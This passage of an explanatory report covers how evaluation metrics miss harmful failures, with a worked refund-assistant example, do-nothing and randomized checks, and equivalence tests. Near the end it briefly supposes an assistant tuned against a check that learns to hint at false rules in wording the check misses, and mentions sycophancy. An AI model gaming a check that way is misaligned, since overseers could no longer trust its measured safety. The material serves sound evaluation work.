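Medicine also has the most specific guidance. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for studies of medical prediction models, whether they use traditional statistics or machine learning. *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024) lists discrimination and calibration, including calibration plots, as the minimum to report. It also includes confidence intervals and results for important groups of patients, such as each sex. Authors who compare models should explain how they decide which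 is better. All authors should say where to find the study's protocol, registration, data and code, or say that these are unavailable.

A study that followed this guidance would let readers see miscalibration at the time of publication, but not later drift. Many authors don't follow such guidance. Liu and colleagues conclude that cardiovascular AI research has still not fully adopted the principles of an earlier version of TRIPOD, from 2015.

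Machine-learning guidance puts more weight on random variation. NeurIPS, a major conference, uses a checklist to ask authors whether their main results have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, and what variation these cover (the checklist is reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, 2026). This helps readers judge whether a difference is noise, but not whether a metric misses changes in harmful failures.

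Singh proposes that authors evaluating compressed models declare a margin, test for equivalence within it, report churn beside the net change, compare the number of questions with the number required, and release the individual outputs.

### Why single scores persist

Published evaluations rely on a few simple scores partly because researchers can compare a new translation system with one from ten years ago only on a score that the old paper reported, which favours the continued use of BLEU. Cost is another reason. Bean and colleagues note that free-text answers are more realistic than multiple choice but harder and more expensive to evaluate. Ranking models on a leaderboard also requires a single number. Hutchinson and colleagues describe a social desire for a few simple scores, which has led some evaluations to average accuracy with correlation.

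A single score may also be enough for a research paper's purpose. For example, accuracy on familiar data is reasonable evidence of whether one learning method generalises better than another. The problem arises when a buyer treats the same figure as evidence that a model is safe for a particular use.

The best argument for a single score is that several scores let authors choose the most flattering one. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as an old one, and authors compare them on ten independent measures. If each measure has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that the new model is significantly better, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real measures overlap, which usually lowers this chance, but authors can still put the best result in the headline.

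In Singh's review, the number of claims with too few test questions depended on how Singh interpreted the rules, even though they were registered in advance. The count went from one to five, then to four and back to one, as the interpretation changed. The higher counts came from treating each source's largest reported difference as its margin. Singh disclosed every change, so readers can judge the final choice.

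Authors can also choose how to compute a single score. Singh kept a model's text the same and changed only the rule for extracting the final answer, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Authors therefore need to fix both the metric and the scoring procedure in advance.

Flores and colleagues argue that the choice of score should depend on the decision it will inform. If a clinic treats everyone above a known risk threshold, net benefit is suitable. If it has a limited number of places but doesn't yet know how many, AUC is a better fit. If it treats patients independently but hasn't settled on a threshold, they recommend a proper score such as the Brier score, which weights every threshold from 0 to 100% equally. They also propose a version that covers only the thresholds the clinic might plausibly use.

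This version can distinguish between two models that tied on the Brier score in an earlier example. Half of the patients had a true risk of 10% and half had 30%. One model gave everyone a risk of 20%, while the other gave the two groups 20% and 40%. The models lead to different decisions only at thresholds between 20% and 40%, where the higher-risk group is treated under the second model but not the first. Treating that group is right at thresholds below 30% and wrong above, and the gains and losses cancel over the whole range. The second model would score better if the range were limited to 20% to 30%, and the first would score better from 30% to 40%. Authors who chose the range after seeing the results could therefore make either model come out ahead.

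## How to test a metric for blindness before deployment

A team preparing a release can test its metrics first. For each failure that matters, the team needs to know how common or severe it must become before any metric changes noticeably. The team can find this out by following the six steps below.

The steps use an invented example. An online shop is about to release a new version of an assistant that answers questions about refunds. The shop's headline metric is the average score, from 1 to 5, that an LLM judge gives the replies. The shop worries that the new version may invent refund rules, such as a 60-day return period instead of the real 30 days.

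### Step 1: List the failures that would block a release

A metric can be blind to one failure and not another, so the team has to name the failures before it can test for blindness. Each description should be specific enough that two people reading the same reply would usually agree on whether the failure happened. "States a refund rule that is not in the shop's written policy" is specific enough, but "gives untrustworthy answers" is too vague. Good sources for the list are complaints, past incidents and the staff who deal with the consequences.

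The team also needs to set a tolerable rate for each failure, the highest rate at which it would still release the system. The shop expects 20,000 refund questions a year and could afford to honour about 100 invented rules, so it sets the rate for inventing rules at 0.5%. Showing one customer another customer's address is worse, so the shop sets a much lower rate for it.

A limit of one in 10,000 is more useful than a limit of zero, which teams are often tempted to write, because it implies a test of about 30,000 replies, by the calculation in step 5. No test of limited size can show that a rate is zero, so in practice teams treat a limit of zero as met if they saw no failures, and nobody asks how many replies they checked.

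### Step 2: Write down what the metric reads

The team should list every input to the score, then ask whether a system with the failure and a system without it could produce the same inputs. If they could, the formula would give both systems the same score, so no experiment is needed to show that the metric is blind to the failure. AUC, for instance, depends on the predictions only through their order, so it doesn't change when every predicted risk doubles.

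The prompt for the shop's LLM judge contains the customer's latest question, the reply and the refund policy, so the judge could detect an invented rule. It can't detect a reply that contradicts a promise the assistant made two messages before, because the prompt leaves out earlier messages.

Relying on a metric's name or documentation instead of its code is a mistake. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that a tool in MedAgentBench, a test of agents that work with medical records, reported success without writing anything to the record. The grader looked for the success message in the transcript and didn't check the record. In AgentDojo, the car-rental tool leaves the end time out of the stored booking, so a check of that booking can't distinguish a two-day rental from a two-week one.

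The changes a team uses to test a metric need the same scrutiny. Mozaffari and Nadi list what each of their changes destroys, what it preserves and what it fails to remove despite its name. Rotating a recording of eye movements around the centre of the screen changes where each glance lands but not its distance from the centre. A classifier that only separates people who look at the middle from people who look at the edges would therefore perform exactly as before.

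### Step 3: Build failing versions, harmless changes and repeated runs

If the failure could change the metric's score, the team still has to measure by how much. It can add the failure to good outputs at several levels of severity, varying either the share of replies with an invented rule or how far the invented rule is from the real one. One level isn't enough because the score may not fall steadily as severity increases. BERTScore, for example, did not fall steadily in the workflow study.

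Harmless changes, such as rewording, show whether the score reacts to the failure or to any edit. Repeated runs on identical outputs show how much the score varies by itself. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives 5% as the typical share of verdicts that change when certain judges score the same items again. With that much noise, it takes about 185 items to detect a five-percentage-point increase in changed verdicts, and 477 to detect a three-point increase.

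In the example, the shop's team inserts an invented rule into 200 good replies, and their average score falls by 0.3. Rewording the same replies lowers it by only 0.01. The judge's scores are therefore sensitive to invented rules, but only weakly, because the 0.3 drop is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.8 in scores for ordinary replies.

Teams can easily forget to check that the altered versions contain the intended change. When Kanda and colleagues used GPT-4o to alter workflows, 18% of the versions with deleted steps and 45% of the reworded versions failed automatic checks on the number of steps altered. The researchers had models redo nearly all of the failed versions. Without the checks, they might have blamed the metrics for missing changes that weren't there.

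At least one failing version should also contain an improvement, because real updates usually change several things at once. If the shop's update makes replies friendlier, which adds 0.1 to the average score, but also invents a rule in 20% of them, which subtracts 0.06, the average still rises by 0.04.

### Step 4: Find the smallest severity the metric detects

The team plans to score 1,000 replies from each version. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

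0.8 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.036.

A difference of less than about two standard errors, or 0.07, could easily be due to chance. If a share *r* of the new version's replies contain an invented rule, the average drops by 0.3*r*. The drop reaches two standard errors when *r* is about 24%.

The judge's average therefore cannot reliably detect a rate below about 24%, which is 48 times the tolerable rate. At 24%, the assistant would mislead 4,800 customers a year, and the measured drop would still exceed the threshold only about half the time. The rate would have to be about 34% for an 80% chance of detection.

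Scoring more replies lowers the smallest detectable rate, but halving that rate takes four times as many replies. Detecting a rate of 0.5% would take about 2.3 million replies per version. Giving both versions the same questions also helps, since a hard question tends to lower both scores. If the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the smallest detectable rate falls from 24% to 17%.

Asking the judge to choose the better of two replies also has limits. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge that compared each pair twice, with the order swapped. When the two models were close in quality, 15% to 23% of comparisons gave no usable verdict, because the judge called a tie or changed its choice when the order changed. By the paper's calculation, detecting a three-point advantage takes 2,737 prompts.

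At the tolerable rate of invented rules, the overall average would fall by 0.0015, and this is the result that matters. The score fell clearly in step 3, but every altered reply in that test contained an invented rule, so a team that relies on that drop may overestimate how well the average would reveal them in deployment.

### Step 5: Add a direct measure for each failure missed

A direct measure counts the failure itself. The shop could have a judge check only whether each reply states a refund rule that isn't in the policy, and have a person read every reply the judge flags.

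Direct measures can be much simpler than the system they check. In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, Lu and Yan (2026) tested detectors that look for unusual graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. They planted structural changes while controlling for graph size. Most of the 12 detectors in an established benchmark missed many changes that simple counts of small patterns revealed.

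Suppose the shop's direct check finds no invented rules in 1,000 replies. If the true rate is *p* and the replies are independent, the probability of finding none is (1 − *p*)^1,000. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the probability for *n* replies to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

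*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 1,000 replies, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, the check would have been more than 95% likely to find at least one invented rule. The bound is below the tolerable rate of 0.5%, so the new version passes. It would also pass with one invented rule, which gives a bound of 0.47%. It would fail with two, which give a bound of 0.63%.

| Replies per version | Lowest rate that the average score detects | Upper bound if the direct check finds none |
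|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 7.5% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 2.4% | 0.003% |

Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use it, as regulators require, to set an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that never occurred in a drug's trials. The true rate may be far below that bound.

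The usual error is to quote the bound without asking what the check could have found. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search for side effects was before interpreting a count of zero. If the shop's check catches only 80% of invented rules, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.37%. The shop can measure that share with the 200 altered replies from step 3. The bound for a given topic also depends on how many replies cover it. If only 100 of the 1,000 had been about refunds, the bound for refund questions would have been 3%.

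False alarms complicate matters if no person reads the flagged replies. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit for a judge's errors. If the judge flags a share TPR of real failures and a share FPR of good replies, a tolerable failure rate α corresponds to a flag rate of

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

With a TPR of 95%, an FPR of 1% and a tolerable failure rate of 0.5%, the expected flag rate is 1.47%. In 1,000 replies, the shop would expect about 10 flags from a perfect assistant and 15 from one that fails at the tolerable rate. The count typically varies by about three either way, so 1,000 replies aren't enough to tell the two apart reliably.

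Finally, the team runs all its measures together on every failing version. At least one measure should go outside its limit each time, and none should on the good version or the harmless changes. In Bajaj's notation, δ should be 1 for every failing version.

### Step 6: Repeat the test when something changes

The results apply to one scorer, one test set and one kind of system. A new scorer may detect different errors, a new product line may bring questions that the test set lacks, and a stronger assistant may invent more plausible rules. After each change, the team can rescore the same altered replies and compare the results with the earlier ones instead of repeating the whole test.

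Teams usually remember to retest after changing the model but not after changing the scoring code. In Singh's GSM8K example, accuracy was lower under a strict answer-extraction rule, largely because the rule rejected answers containing a dollar sign. In a further test on 200 problems, switching to the strict rule changed the scores of 91 answers from right to wrong, about 1.6 times the churn from quantizing the same model.

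### Do-nothing checks

A system that does nothing is one failing version that takes almost no effort to build. Any credit it receives shows how much of the score a system can earn without doing any work.

τ-bench tests agents on customer-service tasks for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Its grader checks the final state of the database and, for some tasks, whether the reply contains certain text. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the correct database is an unchanged one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stops immediately gets 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. A score of 40% on the airline tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do the job.

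An injected-error test could miss a grader's tendency to give credit for some missing actions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that corrupting one entry written to the database in a successful τ-bench run correctly lowered the score from 1 to 0, but an empty run still passed five of the 115 shop tasks. The grader therefore needs both an injected-error test and an empty-run test.

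### A robot leaderboard that charged for success

A do-nothing check also exposed a serious fault in VLA-Arena, a safety leaderboard for AI models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The leaderboard reports a success rate and a safety cost for each model, and a lower cost is supposed to mean safer behaviour. Knocking an object over, for example, adds 10 units to the cost.

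Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, kept the robot still and ran the leaderboard's released check for fallen objects. The check reported 87% of teapots as fallen, and every object in another set of tasks. A newer version of the evaluator reported no falls in 5,720 checks.

The released check compared each object's position with a stored starting position that was wrong. For teapots, the software saved a random orientation, then placed the teapot differently without updating the saved value. For the other objects, the stored position was about 7 cm too high, so each one seemed to have dropped.

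The evaluator added a penalty for falls only when the robot completed its task, so a model that succeeded more often received more penalties for falls that had not happened. Jiang scored the same recorded runs of two models, π₀ and SmolVLA, with both versions of the evaluator.

| | π₀ | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89% | 36% |
| Safety cost, released evaluator | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Safety cost, newer evaluator | 1.1 | 15.3 |

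SmolVLA looked safer than π₀ under the released evaluator, but π₀ looked much safer under the newer one. Without the penalty for falls, the released evaluator gave the two models almost the same cost. Jiang also used the results from the motionless robot to predict the penalties for falls on a different set of tasks. For three models, the actual penalties were 2% to 7% higher than predicted.

The leaderboard's total cost for a motionless robot would not have revealed the fault. A robot that never moves rarely completes a task, so the evaluator would have added little or nothing to its total for the falsely reported falls. Jiang found the fault by reading the fall check separately, which is a good reason to run do-nothing checks on each component of a score.

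Passing the do-nothing check doesn't make the newer evaluator a good measure of safety. A fall check that always reported "no fall" would pass too. The newer evaluator's fall check detects only objects tilted by more than 30 degrees, so it would miss a cup that fell to the floor and landed upright. Most of SmolVLA's higher cost under this evaluator comes from contact with obstacles during failed attempts. Jiang doesn't treat either ranking as a valid ranking of safety.

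The developers had called the revision a "non-breaking" bug fix and had not documented its effect on the scores. Jiang found that 26 of the leaderboard's 30 entries were compatible with the faulty versions, although the published numbers aren't enough to prove which version produced them. The version that users install by default still contained the faulty check. Jiang recommends that every leaderboard entry state the evaluator version, and that developers run a do-nothing check automatically whenever they change the evaluator.

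### Randomized checks

A randomized check replaces part of a system or its data with random values. If the score barely changes, it doesn't depend much on what the system had learned there.

This check has been especially informative in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. To score a feature, they have a language model write an explanation of it, then test whether the explanation predicts which words activate the feature.

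In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies had learned nothing about language, but in many settings their features scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as those of the trained models. The gap was larger in the smallest models.

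The score did fall to about chance under a more extreme change, when Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise in place of words. A plausible explanation is that language has structure that survives a random network. A feature that activates only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to explain, and an untrained model can produce one. A simple measure of how many different words activate each feature did distinguish the trained models from their random copies. In later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words, while most features in the random copies still responded to only one or a few.

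In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and fixed part of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, on a test of whether single features identify concepts, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a test of editing the model through its features.

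These results show that high scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's real features. They don't show that sparse autoencoders learn nothing useful, because part of each autoencoder tested still learned from data. In a separate experiment with artificial data, where the researchers knew all 3,200 true features, three of four designs found only 7% to 9% of them but accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

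Randomizing the labels can expose a different fault, in which the score comes from the wrong signal. In one of Mozaffari and Nadi's datasets, a classifier used programmers' eye movements to predict whether they had understood a piece of code, with an AUC of 0.72. Most of the wrong answers concerned one of two programs. When the researchers shuffled the right and wrong answers among readers of the same program, the AUC was still 0.71, so the classifier was mostly detecting which program was on the screen.

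### Showing that two versions are equivalent

Sometimes a team makes a change that shouldn't affect quality, such as compressing a model, and wants evidence that it didn't. A small test can miss a large difference, but many teams conclude that the versions are the same if they don't find a significant one. For example, if a compressed model loses eight right answers and gains three on a 50-question test, its accuracy drops by ten percentage points, yet the difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.23).

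An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the versions are the same. The team sets an equivalence margin *m* in advance, and two tests must then rule out a loss of *m* or more and a gain of *m* or more, respectively. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits the method to Schuirmann and Westlake. In practice, the team checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −*m* and *m*. The table shows four invented results for a margin of two points.

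| 90% interval for the change in accuracy | Significant difference | Equivalent within two points |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 to +0.6 | No | Yes |
| −3.5 to +0.9 | No | No |
| −1.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| −5.1 to −2.3 | Yes | No |

The second result is common, and people misread it as equivalence more often than the others. When Singh compared compressed models with their originals, 69% of the comparisons for volunteers' copies and 78% for a vendor's copies showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within two points.

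Singh's formula for the number of questions needed is

*n* = ((*z*₁₋α + *z*₁₋β) × √*d* / *m*)²,

where *d* is the churn. With an error rate α of 5% in each test and a target power of 80%, the two *z* values are 1.645 and 0.842. Churn appears because each question changes the total by +1, −1 or 0, so the variance per question equals *d* when the true net change is zero. For the MMLU benchmark, where the median churn was 14%, a margin of two points gives

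*n* = (2.487 × √0.14 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,164.

A one-point margin needs four times as many questions, or 8,656. A two-point margin also needs 8,656 if the compressed model is truly one point worse, because only one point of the margin is left.

The formula underestimates the number of questions needed when the true difference is zero. With 2,164 questions, each of the two tests fails 20% of the time. One fails when the measured change is too low and the other when it is too high, so both succeed only 60% of the time. To reach 80%, each test may fail only 10% of the time, which raises the requirement to about 2,998 questions. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a neuroscience paper, makes this correction by using β/2 in place of β.

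*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how sensitive LLM judges are to their prompts, shows how a finding of no difference can mislead. An earlier version used three judges from one vendor and reported no effect on a factuality task. With 24 judges, only four had an estimated effect small enough to count as negligible. For ten of the 24, the test was too small to detect an effect as large as the one it measured.

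Showing that two versions score about the same on a blind metric does not rule out a change in the failure the metric misses. If the shop showed that its average judge score had changed by less than 0.05, up to 17% of the new version's replies could still contain invented rules, even if no other improvement offset their effect on the score.

### One average or a separate limit for each measure

A team with several measures can combine them into one score or set a limit for each. In an average, a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. In Kadadekar's most extreme case, BERTScore rose by 8.5 points while refusals fell by 68.2. An overall score weighted 90% on BERTScore and 10% on refusals would rise by 0.8 points.

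Giving refusals more weight would reveal this case, but a gain elsewhere could still mask a smaller fall in refusals. Separate limits avoid this problem. Kadadekar concluded that good scores on quality can't justify skipping a direct safety test.

A system can stay just under a separate limit for each kind of failure and still fail often overall. If a team allows ten kinds of failure at 0.5% each, up to 5% of replies could contain a failure. The team can prevent this by also limiting the share of replies with any serious failure. An average is still useful for choosing among versions that meet all the limits, because the team has already accepted trade-offs within those limits.

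### Limits of the procedure

The procedure tests only the failures on the list. In April 2025, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so testing its metrics against its existing list of failures would not have helped. Some people should therefore use each new version without a checklist, and the team should add any new kind of failure they find to the list.

Every added measure also brings false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 LLM-based checks at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for education. Once real failures became rare, a false-alarm rate of 1% was enough to overwhelm the people reviewing the flags. If 21 checks each wrongly flagged 1% of good replies independently, 19% of good replies would get at least one flag. The paper recommends tying each check to failures that would lead to a change in the product, and keeping a set of severe cases that the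 checks must always flag, so that efforts to reduce false alarms don't make the checks useless.

A direct measure can stop working once a team optimizes for it. If the shop tunes its assistant until the check finds no invented rules, the assistant may learn to answer every refund question with a link to the policy. It may also learn to hint at false rules in wording the check doesn't detect. Tracking how many customers get a useful answer would reveal the first problem, and having people read a random sample of replies the check passed could reveal the second.

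Choosing the version with the best test result can also inflate a score. In Lu and Yan's study, some published code saved a detector's state throughout training and kept the state with the highest AUC on the test data. Across 12 detectors and nine datasets, this raised the average AUC by 5.1 points compared with using the final state. When the researchers chose the state using one half of the test data and measured its AUC on the other half, about half of that gain disappeared. The shop should keep some of its refund questions out of all tuning and selection, and use them only for the final check.
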